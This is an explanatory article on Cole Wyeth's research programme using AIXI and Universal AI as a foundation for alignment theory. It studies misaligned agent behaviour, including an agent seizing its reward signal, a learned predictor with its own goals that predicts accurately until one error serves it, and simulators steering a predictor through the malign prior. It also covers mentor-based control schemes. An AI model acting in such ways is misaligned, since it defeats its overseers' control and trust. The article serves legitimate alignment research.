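# Cole Wyeth on AIXI and Universal AI as a Foundation for Alignment

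## Who is Cole Wyeth, and what is AIXI?

Cole Wyeth is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Waterloo. He works on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, and argues that it should be the common basis for the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. Marcus Hutter, now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced AIXI in 2000. The agent begins with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, treats simpler ones as more likely, and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists study it because it defines very good learning and planning exactly enough for them to prove theorems about it.

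Wyeth is a doctoral student. His profile on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment theory first appears, lists Ming Li as his supervisor and Hutter as his adviser. Li co-wrote a standard textbook on algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Wyeth says in the profile that in academic papers he tries to make only central claims that he could still stand by in ten years, while he writes forum posts to learn, and the discussion afterwards often changes his mind again. He no longer holds several of the opinions in those posts, so the date of each post matters.

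Wyeth sets out his research programme in *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of posts. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, supported the research. In the series, he argues that Universal AI (UAI) should be a central paradigm for agent foundations, a mathematical branch of alignment research. UAI is the theory of AIXI, its variants and the prediction method they are built on. In July 2026 Wyeth and his colleagues announced AIXI Labs, a safety organisation devoted to the same approach.

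He has also worked to teach the subject to alignment researchers. In August 2025 he announced a website and community for people who study AIXI, in *Launching new AIXI research community website + reading group(s)*. The idea came from Hutter, who had more applicants for supervision than he could take on and wanted to connect them with other senior researchers. Wyeth built most of the site. A reading group began in September, and 20 to 25 people attended its first session. The group used *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a 500-page book by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt. It is written for late undergraduates and includes a long chapter on the mathematics they need.

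Wyeth's most accessible piece is *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory*, a post from December 2025. It lists fifteen aphorisms about reasoning, most of them under the name of a theorem or technical idea, with almost no explanation. He warns that many are not direct translations of theorems. Some are hard to understand until you know the mathematics, but then they are rather good, so a few appear below next to the ideas they summarize.

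### Predicting with every program at once

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In each cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of chess, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every history.

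To choose well, the agent has to predict how an unknown environment will respond to each action. Hutter based his solution on a universal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964.

In Solomonoff's setting, the task is to predict the next symbol in a string, and there are no actions. Each program for a universal computer $U$, a machine that can run any program, is a hypothesis about the source of the string. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, which is the chance of producing exactly that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Shorter programs start with much more weight, but as Wyeth puts it, "Anything with a finite description gets nonzero probability."

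Learning then follows Bayes' rule. Any program whose output contradicts the data is eliminated, and the weights of the remaining programs are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the string so far is 010101. One remaining program alternates 0 and 1 forever, and another prints 010101 and then only ones. The alternating program is shorter and so has more weight, which means the prediction leans towards 0. If the next symbol is 1, the alternating program is permanently eliminated.

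The probability of a whole string $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$. These probabilities form the universal distribution, and prediction with it is Solomonoff induction. There is a second way to build it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, list all the hypotheses that a program can approximate from below, including those that involve chance, and mix them:

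$$\xi_U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

Here $\nu_i(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under hypothesis $i$, and $w_i$ is that hypothesis's weight. The weights must be positive and add up to no more than one, as with $w_i = 1/(i(i+1))$. The formula implies that $\xi_U(x)$ is at least $w_i\,\nu_i(x)$ for every $i$. So if hypothesis 7 is true, the mixture assigns the data at least $w_7$ times their true probability, however long the data run.

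That inequality yields strong guarantees. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of AIXI* that Solomonoff induction converges quickly to the right beliefs for data from any computable source. If a predictor who knew the source would make $E$ errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most $E$ plus a term that grows like the square root of $E$.

### Programs that fall silent

Some programs get stuck. A program may print six symbols and then compute for ever without printing a seventh. Its weight counts towards the probability of the six-symbol string, but not towards any seven-symbol string. An ordinary probability distribution over strings of 0s and 1s has to divide the probability of $x$ completely between $x0$ and $x1$. A semimeasure meets only the weaker condition

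$$\nu(x) \ge \nu(x0) + \nu(x1)$$

and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss. In a simple case from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the empty string has probability 1, while "0" and "1" have 1/4 each. The remaining half belongs to the possibility that no symbol ever arrives.

Removing the stuck programs would be neater, but no general procedure can identify them. Alan Turing proved that no such procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, and for the same reason none can tell whether a program will keep printing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) traces the need for semimeasures to this halting problem. Wyeth calls the result a "Grain of Ignorance" because one can never think for long enough to know that no more thinking is needed.

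The meaning of the missing probability is open to dispute. The 2016 paper treats it as the agent's estimate of its own chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a chance of death, and find it equally natural to regard it as ignorance about what comes next. The usual definition of AIXI's expected reward assigns zero reward to the missing part. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 per step, and another gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$, the safe action is worth 1 in total and the risky one 2/3.

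### The formula

AIXI is what results when the programs also receive the agent's actions as input and print percepts in reply. Hutter's simplest version fits on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of program $q$, as before, and $U$ is the universal computer that runs it.
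- The condition under the last sum admits only those programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$. The percepts before cycle $k$ are the ones that the agent really received, so a program that contradicts the past contributes nothing. This is where the learning happens.
- $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life, and $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ is all the reward from now until then.
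- Each $\sum_{o r}$ adds up the results over every percept that might arrive in that cycle, each with its weight.
- Each $\max$ supposes that the agent will take the best action in that later cycle, once it has seen what came before it. The dots stand for the cycles in between.
- $\arg\max$ returns the action that attains the highest total, where $\max$ would return the total itself.

AIXI alternates between choosing its best action and averaging over the environment's possible replies, much as a chess program alternates between its own best move and its opponent's best reply. Strictly, the weights of the surviving programs should be rescaled to add up to one, but that would divide every action's total by the same number, so the choice would stay the same. AIXI needs no changes to handle randomness, because Hutter treats random environments as mixtures of deterministic programs.

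Choosing the possible actions and percepts, the lifetime $m$ and the machine $U$ fully specifies the formula. Hutter emphasized this in 2012, calling AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his) and describing it as more a definition than an algorithm.

AIXI cannot be an algorithm, because the universal distribution it uses cannot be computed exactly. One can approximate the distribution from below by running all programs in parallel, a little at a time, and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with $x$. The estimate never decreases, which is what Wyeth means by "Thinking longer should make you less surprised." But nobody can tell at any point how much weight remains to be added.

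AIXI is even harder to compute. Hutter wrote in 2012 that its actions were limit-computable, meaning that a program could make guesses that converge to the right answer, though one never knows how close they are. Leike and Hutter corrected this in 2015 for the standard agent with an infinite future. One difficulty is that when two actions have exactly the same value, computation may never reveal that they are equal. The other is that the original definition of expected reward assumed the agent survives forever. With a better definition, an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit-computable. Practical programs use much rougher approximations. By 2012, one scaled-down version had learned to play Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

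### A lever that the agent never pulls

Suppose, for example, that AIXI faces a lever and that only two programs, one 3 bits long and the other 5, are consistent with everything it has seen. Pulling the lever ends all reward permanently under the 3-bit program but gives a reward of 1 per step forever under the 5-bit program. Leaving it alone gives a reward of 0.5 per step under both.

The weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$. Normalized to sum to 1, they are 0.8 for the 3-bit program and 0.2 for the 5-bit program. Pulling the lever is therefore worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 per step, against 0.5 for leaving it alone. With a hundred steps left, that is 20 against 50. AIXI leaves the lever alone and receives 0.5, as both programs predicted, so the weights don't change and it makes the same choice in every later cycle. Because it never pulls the lever, it never learns which program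 is right. If the 5-bit program is right, AIXI forgoes half of the available reward for the rest of its life, even though every choice it made was optimal under its own weights.

Solomonoff induction doesn't have this problem, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted and can correct its errors. An agent sees only the consequences of what it does, so if a mistaken belief keeps it away from the lever, it never sees the evidence against that belief. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) states the general result that no universal prior makes the agent explore enough, and AIXI keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely.

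AIXI's decision depends on the lengths of the two programs, which in turn depend on the choice of $U$. If both programs had the same length, pulling and waiting would each be worth 0.5. On a machine that swapped the lengths, pulling would be worth 0.8 per step and AIXI would pull at once. It would immediately learn which program was right, but if it was the ruinous one, the knowledge would come too late to be useful. Adding an incentive to explore doesn't solve this, because an exploring agent would pull ruinous levers too. Aslanides, who built an online guide to AIXI and related agents, calls such irreversible situations traps and considers them central to many of the negative results about agents in general environments.

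Agent foundations research seeks a mathematical theory of agents as groundwork for alignment, and its researchers usually cite AIXI as an example of what such a theory should not be. Alex Altair, who works in the field, welcomed a new AIXI textbook in *New intro textbook on AIXI* (2024) but also listed the standard complaints, including that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for agents and that AIXI is not "embedded". The second complaint is that AIXI interacts with its world from outside, as a person plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons, whereas any real AI would be a physical part of the world it acts on.

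## Why does he want alignment theory built on AIXI, and do the objections to its goals and priors succeed?

In January 2025 Wyeth responded to nearly all the standard criticisms in a long post originally titled "Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI". He later changed "Rebuttals" to "Responses", called the original a "drastic overstatement", and wrote that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. These concessions don't undermine his case for AIXI, because it depends on AIXI's failures as much as on its strengths.

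Wyeth starts from a claim that even critics usually accept, that AIXI is an excellent model of superintelligence in a restricted setting, roughly that of an agent with unlimited computing power that stands outside its world. If the model falls short in a way that matters for alignment, he wants a proof of exactly how. An informal objection may be right without anyone knowing which assumption it depends on, whereas a theorem would identify the assumption and so help to show where alignment is hard. His example is computational complexity theorists, who routinely prove theorems about the obstacles they meet. For instance, a proof that direct approximations of AIXI can't improve themselves might also reveal the minimum an AI needs to do so, which would be useful to Wyeth because he wants to delay self-improving AI.

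He also argues that AIXI is a Schelling point for agent foundations, an option people can settle on because each expects the others to choose it. The field has split into approaches, each with its own tools, but most of its researchers know AIXI at least slightly and borrow ideas from algorithmic information theory. This is a fair reason for them to use AIXI as a shared language, but a weak reason to think it suits the problem.

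Many of his colleagues doubt that any existing theory does. They often say "we are confused about agency" and give this as a reason to delay AI until the mathematics is ready. Wyeth responded in February 2026 with *We are confused about agency*, in which he put about 65% on "confused" being simply the wrong description. He argued that statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts for describing agents, and that agency may resemble biological life, which has some unifying principles and many mechanisms. He would rather name particular confusions that matter for safety, such as what it would mean to read a learned system's knowledge, or for one system to reliably let another correct it.

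A critic replied in the comments that the problem is the current paradigm, expected utility maximization. In the critic's view, its anomalies suggest that a better paradigm remains to be found, as anomalies in physics did before Einstein. Wyeth answered that the paradigm works well for ideal agents, and that he sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. Another commenter pointed out that a biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but still lacked fundamental concepts. Nobody in the thread could show whether a clean theory of limited agents exists. If one does, people working on AIXI may be spending their time on a special case of it.

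### How much of an AI can its designers see?

In March 2026 Wyeth added an argument about what he calls access level, meaning how much of an AI's inner workings a safety method assumes people can see or change. He thinks most research programmes get this wrong in one direction or the other. Assistance games, in which an AI helps a person whose goals it must infer, treat the person as a ready-made object in the AI's model of the world. Singular learning theory, which studies the fine structure of a network as it learns, may work at too fine a level of detail, because someone who understood that structure would still have to know which behaviour to select.

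AIXI's hypotheses are programs that generate its inputs, and none of them has a part labelled "human". People couldn't reliably interpret these programs either, because by Rice's theorem no general procedure can determine from a program's code what it will do. Designers can still use the predictions and the plans based on them. Universal AI therefore assumes a black-box predictor plus planning towards reward, which Wyeth considers similar to modern machine learning. A language model, for example, gives explicit probabilities for the next word, but its inner workings are mostly opaque.

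The likeness is weaker for planning. Reinforcement learning shapes a model's behaviour directly and exposes no explicit plan, so Wyeth concedes that universal AI may still assume people have more access than they do. This concession matters more than he acknowledges, because he also thinks these systems increasingly get their capabilities from training on reward. He also warns readers that his career gives him an incentive to judge AIXI kindly. By July 2026 he was provisionally taking what he called a "modest stance" that no model simpler than AIXI can express what makes a superintelligence hard to align.

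### Goals other than reward

AIXI pursues only reward, which gives a capable agent a motive to seize control of the reward signal. One reader of the 2025 post objected that an aligned AI should care about the future only through what people want for it. Wyeth replied that the reward formulation was a product of its time. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each complete history and need not depend on reward.

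Their main condition is that $u$ be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. This guarantees that an optimal policy exists, which may not be true otherwise. For example, suppose an agent can collect a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ by acting at step $t$. Acting at step 10 gives 0.9 and acting at step 100 gives 0.99, so the agent always gains by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

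A general utility function also forces a decision about the programs that fall silent. If the missing probability is the chance of death, the designer must assign utilities to histories that stop. If it is ignorance, the history continues and the agent simply has no prediction for it. Take the earlier example in which "0" and "1" have probability 1/4 each and half is missing. Read as ignorance, the missing half could belong to either symbol in any proportion, so the true probability of "0" lies anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. The semimeasure then stands for a whole set of distributions, and Wyeth and Hutter reduce the set to one value with the Choquet integral. For a bounded utility that is never negative,

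$$\oint u\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db = \min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Core}(\nu)} \int u\,dp$$

The middle expression adds up, over every level $b$, the probability that the utility is at least $b$. On the right, $\mathrm{Core}(\nu)$ contains every ordinary distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does, and the minimum is reached at the worst of them. If "0" is worth 10 and "1" is worth 2, the worst distribution gives the missing half to "1", and the value is 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 2 = 4.

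The two readings can recommend opposite actions. In the earlier example of a safe action that pays 1 and a risky one that pays 2 but may end the interaction, the safe policy was worth 1 and the risky one 2/3, because termination meant no more reward. An agent that always takes the risk receives its $t$-th payment with probability $2^{-t}$, and the discount multiplies that payment by $2^{-t}$ again, which gives

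$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2\cdot 2^{-t} = 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 4^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Now treat the missing probability as ignorance and fill it with the worst reward available. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst is 1. At step $t$ the risky policy gets 2 with probability $2^{-t}$ and 1 otherwise, an average of $1 + 2^{-t}$, and its total value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\left(1 + 2^{-t}\right) = 1 + \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{3}$$

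The safe policy has no missing probability and stays at 1, so the ranking flips. Even the worst case after a breakdown gives as much reward as the safe action ever does, so the agent loses nothing by taking the risk.

If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst case would be 0 and the risky policy would fall back to 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this agreement holds whenever rewards are never negative and can be 0. One can therefore read standard AIXI as pessimistic about what it can't predict, without any mention of death.

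Another advantage of the ignorance reading is that subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which policy the agent prefers. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* showed that an agent that knows its environment will avoid death if rewards run from 0 to 1, and seek it if they run from −1 to 0. On the death reading, a similar reversal happens here if one subtracts 3 from every reward. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent switches to the risky policy. On the worst-case reading, both values fall by exactly 3 and the order stays the same. The drawback is that the results depend heavily on which reward the designer lists as the worst.

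The Choquet integral also makes values easier to compute. If a program can approximate the utility function and the agent's beliefs from below, a program can also approximate the best achievable value from below. Under the death interpretation, negative rewards can destroy this property. Wyeth and Hutter admit that none of this justifies pessimism in itself.

They do not specify which utility function is aligned. Wyeth has written that choosing one is roughly equivalent to the alignment problem, which AIXI separates from the rest of the design but does not solve. His reply succeeds against the claim that a universal agent must pursue reward, but it does not explain how an AI could care about what people want.

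### Priors that nothing corrects

A good utility function would not help an agent whose beliefs keep it from acting well. The lever in the earlier example was a mild case. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* constructs an extreme one, the dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as always doing nothing. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and pays 0 for ever once it deviates. Then mix the two:

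$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal prior, because every environment keeps some weight. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of the prior predict the same percepts, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other. With rewards between 0 and 1, deviating from $\pi$ is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ on average. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is just under 0.01, so AIXI will follow $\pi$ for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If $\pi$ predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does too, even though random guessing would get about half the bits right.

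Such priors can't be excluded as unnatural by requiring that the universal computer behind them can run an ordinary machine's programs with only a short translator. The dogmatic machine meets that requirement, since for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the translator needs only 7 bits. A translator in the other direction must be longer if $\pi$ is complicated, but "do nothing" is a simple policy. Any such test also needs a reference machine, and nobody has found a natural one. In pure prediction, changing the machine adds only a bounded number of errors. AIXI has no such guarantee, and Leike and Hutter concluded that it is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the machine.

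Wyeth considered this result natural, though some people took it as the end of the AIXI programme. He wrote in 2025 that the choice of machine encodes some knowledge, and that an agent behaves reasonably when it declines to explore because exploring looks too dangerous. AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of what it actually does, so people can correct its misconceptions by supplying a suitable history.

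In the dogmatic case this works at once, because a single recorded deviation followed by a positive reward has probability zero under $\nu$ and so eliminates $\nu$. But another prior could attach the same threat to an action that nobody demonstrated, and whoever supplies the history must already know which actions are safe. Wyeth is right that the theorem leaves AIXI usable as a model, but it does rule out the idea that AIXI is the best agent in any sense independent of its prior.

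Two papers from 2026 take the problem further. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give up the search for an absolute standard of simplicity. They begin with the fact that data alone never determine a prediction. Suppose an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. $19^{16}$ functions fit, divided equally among the 19 possible values at 0. A learner must favour some of these functions in advance, and past experience can't justify that preference, because learning from past problems also requires one.

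They propose favouring programs that are short given everything the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but its title is enough to specify it for someone who has memorized the play. They prove that another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction from that vantage point only to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains information about the data. This is a good answer for prediction but not for an agent, which can hold a false belief about an untried action from any vantage point.

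In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) leave exploration to trusted mentors, who may be people or other AIs, because any policy that is sure to learn the best behaviour must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy the agent. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large loss, $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value drops to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. At almost all steps, the agent performs nearly as well as the best mentor, or better. No simple, checkable kind of event happens for the first time under the agent's own control, so it is as safe as its mentors in that respect. Ebtekar and Cohen identify one version of their pessimistic value as a Choquet integral,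 citing Wyeth and Hutter. The scheme also fits Wyeth's argument about access, since it uses the predictor's values without requiring anyone to read its hypotheses. It assumes safe mentors, which a universal prior can't supply.

### Simulators in the prior

The dogmatic prior arises only if someone chooses a bad machine, but in 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal distribution might be dangerous on any ordinary machine. The distribution favours short programs however long they run, and a short program can simulate a whole universe. Some of those universes may evolve civilizations that want to influence other universes. Such a civilization could simulate beings who rely on the universal distribution, then alter the simulation just after they make an important decision. A predictor that gives these simulations enough weight will predict the interference, and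 an agent that uses its predictions may act to please the simulators.

Wyeth first responded, in January 2025, that nobody had proved this. He thought that being in a simulation was an extra complication that Occam's razor would penalize, and that the hypothesis would lose weight each time no interference occurred. He also thought that if the universal distribution did give the possibility significant weight, perhaps people should take it seriously too, and it would hardly count as an attack.

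He changed his mind at an agent foundations conference, mainly through a conversation with the researcher Sam Eisenstat, and explained why in April 2025 in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Solomonoff induction gives no special weight to the hypothesis that its observations reach a predictor inside the universe, rather than coming from, say, the middle of a star. A program that simulates the true laws of physics therefore needs extra bits to locate a particular robot's sensors. The simulators care only about decision makers, so a program that simulates their universe can leave out most of those bits.

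The argument then depends on whether locating the predictor in the true universe takes more bits than specifying the simulators' laws of physics. If, for example, the location took 300 bits and the simulators' physics took 290, the simulation would have $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times the weight of the true universe. Wyeth doesn't know which number is larger. He thinks the predictor would eventually learn that no one was going to interfere, because moments simple enough to single out become rare. But they become rare slowly, so the expectation of interference could distort decisions for many years.

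He lists many conditions the simulators must meet. Their universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, and they must have a lot of computing power and care about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. The victims' universe must be computable, and the victims must be able to reason about the simulators. Wyeth guessed that the universal distribution probably isn't malign "in practice", and he was unsure whether the question was relevant to alignment. He has since described the argument as plausible but needlessly complicated, an example of the familiar fact that bad priors can prevent exploration.

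One commenter proposed limiting how long each program may run, which keeps a version of the usual error bounds. Another replied that this limit would probably exclude the true universe as a hypothesis, and that the search might instead find a program that is itself a predictor with its own goals. A bound on total error wouldn't stop that program from predicting accurately until a single error would serve those goals. The objection remains a possibility that nobody has formalized, which is close to what Wyeth concluded.

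### Inner alignment

A predictor with its own goals is an example of inner misalignment, the problem that critics find hardest to express in AIXI's terms. Inner alignment concerns whether a trained system pursues the goal its training rewarded or some other goal. A commenter on Wyeth's March 2026 post, who otherwise liked the approach, wrote that AIXI is blind to this problem because the model assumes that one can give the agent any utility function.

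Wyeth agreed that there seemed to be a major obstacle, at least to thinking clearly, and offered a partial analogue. The mechanism that generates rewards is part of AIXI's environment, so AIXI has to learn how it works. If AIXI gave a malign hypothesis too much weight, it could form a deranged belief about what earns reward. It would still maximize expected reward, but from outside it might look as if it had learned the wrong goal.

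Wyeth then asked whether trained systems will pursue reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has argued that reward shapes a system's behaviour without becoming its aim. Wyeth expects this distinction to shrink as companies run models on longer tasks and keep training them during those tasks. He could still imagine it mattering if deployment broke the link between reward and training, if a system became superintelligent, reflected on itself and stopped caring about reward, or if the system had always preferred some proxy that matched reward until circumstances changed.

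Wyeth worried less about the last two after conversations with Michael Cohen, who has spent most of his career on safety in the AIXI setting. Training rewards success across a very wide range of tasks, and people fear these systems because they generalize well. Wyeth asked why a change of date that could scramble a system's goal wouldn't also scramble its abilities. He was still confused about this and didn't want anyone to proceed as if the problem didn't exist. Cohen commented in the thread that inner misalignment "was first conceptualized in the AIXI framework". He considers it compatible with the framework but doesn't expect it to be a likely problem for highly advanced agents.

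Cohen's history doesn't answer the commenter. Evidence about rewards can correct a false belief about them, but a system with a different goal may learn exactly what its trainers reward and still pursue its own goal. AIXI's formula fixes the goal before any learning begins, so it can't explain which goal a training process will produce. Wyeth's argument from good generalization may be right, but it is a conjecture about neural networks that no theorem about AIXI supports. He conceded that results about AIXI hold at best in the limit for real systems, and that the remaining errors could be enough to ruin an attempt to teach an AI human values. He wrote that the AIXI frame leads him to think less about alignment and more about control.

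## Can AIXI describe an agent that is part of its own world?

AIXI treats its world as a player treats a video game, which can respond to the player's actions but can't alter the player's brain. But an embedded agent's hardware is part of its world, so heat, radiation or a person tampering with it could change what the agent computes.

The anvil problem is the standard illustration. AIXI assigns zero probability to a particular computer producing its choices, so a robot running a close approximation of AIXI would have no special reason to avoid dropping an anvil on that computer. It could predict that the anvil would crush the machine and still plan its later actions as usual.

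Wyeth and Hutter responded with a small modification to AIXI. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) illustrates it with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI never learns to avoid those rooms because it plans its actions rather than predicting them, so it enters each time intending to behave properly. At every step, the "hardened" version works out what it should have chosen at each earlier step and compares that with what it did. It attributes any mismatch to the environment, so it can learn to predict and avoid such mismatches.

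This helps only with damage that the agent survives. The agent can't learn from an anvil that destroys its computer, so it would have to generalize from smaller accidents. Wyeth thinks people are in much the same position. They evolved to feel pain, and they managed for thousands of years while believing that the mind was separate from the body. But that evolution involved a great many deaths, and nobody would choose to develop a powerful AI that way.

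### Exposed code

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a different objection with a simulated game. A robot carrying cargo worth \$1 meets an agent carrying cargo worth \$100. The agent will trade only if the first eight registers of the robot's memory hold a simple program that plainly commits the robot to dropping its cargo. A short hard-coded program wins this game. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, never wins however long it trains, because it controls only its output and not the registers that hold its code.

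Wyeth answered in January 2025 that no code implements AIXI itself, so the game tests one approximation of it. He argued that people would do badly too. If a doctor agreed to treat a patient only if a brain scan showed a certain pattern, the patient could do little except direct their attention. A practical approximation of AIXI could do the same if its actions included choosing what to think about.

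He also distinguishes between choosing an action, choosing a policy and choosing which agent to build. An adversary who predicts an agent by simulating it responds only to the agent's policy. Wyeth suspects that an ordinary agent can handle such an adversary, because it can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. An adversary who reads the code without running it may also respond to how the programmer wrote the policy. Wyeth regards that as an engineering problem that no clean decision theory will solve.

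Wyeth's reply narrows the objection but doesn't remove it. Soares called AIXI a useful model and objected only that it can't represent agents that rewrite themselves. Wyeth agrees that the original model doesn't cover self-improvement.

Soares also described a box of prizes that an agent can open by doing a long calculation. The box destroys the prizes if it detects heat from the agent's hardware. Wyeth replied that an approximation of AIXI would learn the connection between calculation and heat if it controlled which computations it ran, and that the game would be unfair if it didn't. But by July 2025 he had stopped believing that AIXI theory could directly address limits on computing power, since an agent without such limits has no reason to save effort or use a calculator. He kept the narrower question of how an agent with unlimited computing power should act when it is part of its world.

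### Actions as evidence

When Wyeth first worked with Hutter, he thought he had a simple answer, which was to use Solomonoff induction on the whole history, actions included. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses describe the agent and its surroundings together. If $h$ is the history so far and the agent now takes action $a$, the weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$ becomes

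$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

A hypothesis therefore gains weight when it predicted the agent's action better than the others did. In ordinary AIXI, only percepts change the weights.

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under one, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9 and the next reward is 1 whether it presses or not. Under the other, it presses with probability 0.1 and the reward is 0 either way. AIXI values pressing and not pressing equally, at 0.5. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 if it presses and 0.1 if it doesn't, although the button doesn't affect the reward. This is a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it is evidence of as well as what it causes. Wyeth thinks such reasoning could be useful in games against copies of oneself.

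The agent's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. No hypothesis therefore describes how the agent behaves, and the usual learning guarantees don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter instead assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

They then test joint AIXI in an environment that only copies the last action, so that pressing 1 gives a reward of 1 and pressing 0 gives 0. Ordinary AIXI handles this environment because the probability it gives to the true percepts never falls below its starting weight on the copying environment. For joint AIXI, some sequence of actions drives this probability to zero. The proof relies on a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, in which an adversary uses the universal distribution's predictions to choose the actions, and the correct copy infinitely often gets a probability well below 1. If that probability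 were 0.9 each time, the true percepts would have a joint probability of at most 0.35 after ten such steps and about 0.00003 after a hundred.

Normalizing the distribution largely fixes this problem. If the universal distribution gives 0.6 to one symbol, 0.1 to the other and 0.3 to neither, dividing by 0.7 turns the first two numbers into 0.86 and 0.14. After normalization, the probability of the true next percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. The adversary therefore succeeds by making it seem likely that no symbol will follow, and never makes the wrong copy seem likely for long. Nobody knows whether normalization also works in environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt it.

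However, joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never choose the ones that cause the failure. No program can generate the adversary's sequence, but an agent that kept pressing 1 would produce a sequence that the universal distribution easily learns. Wyeth and Hutter have shown that the most obvious way of embedding AIXI loses a guarantee, but they have not shown that the resulting agent acts foolishly. Whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments remains open.

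### Agents that predict each other

A predictor that is harder to compute than its hypotheses can't predict another predictor like itself. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, trace the problem to programs that never halt. Solomonoff induction has to keep making predictions even when one of its hypotheses runs forever, so it needs a device that determines which programs halt. But such a device works only for ordinary programs, not for programs that use the device.

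The same problem arises in games. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other if they differ, so each would like to simulate the other. But then the first player simulates the second, who is simulating the first, so neither finishes.

Game theorists usually avoid this regress by assuming a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies (their word for policies) in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This assumption doesn't explain why players who only learn from experience would reach an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that in repeated games such players will come close to one if each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do. This condition is called a grain of truth.

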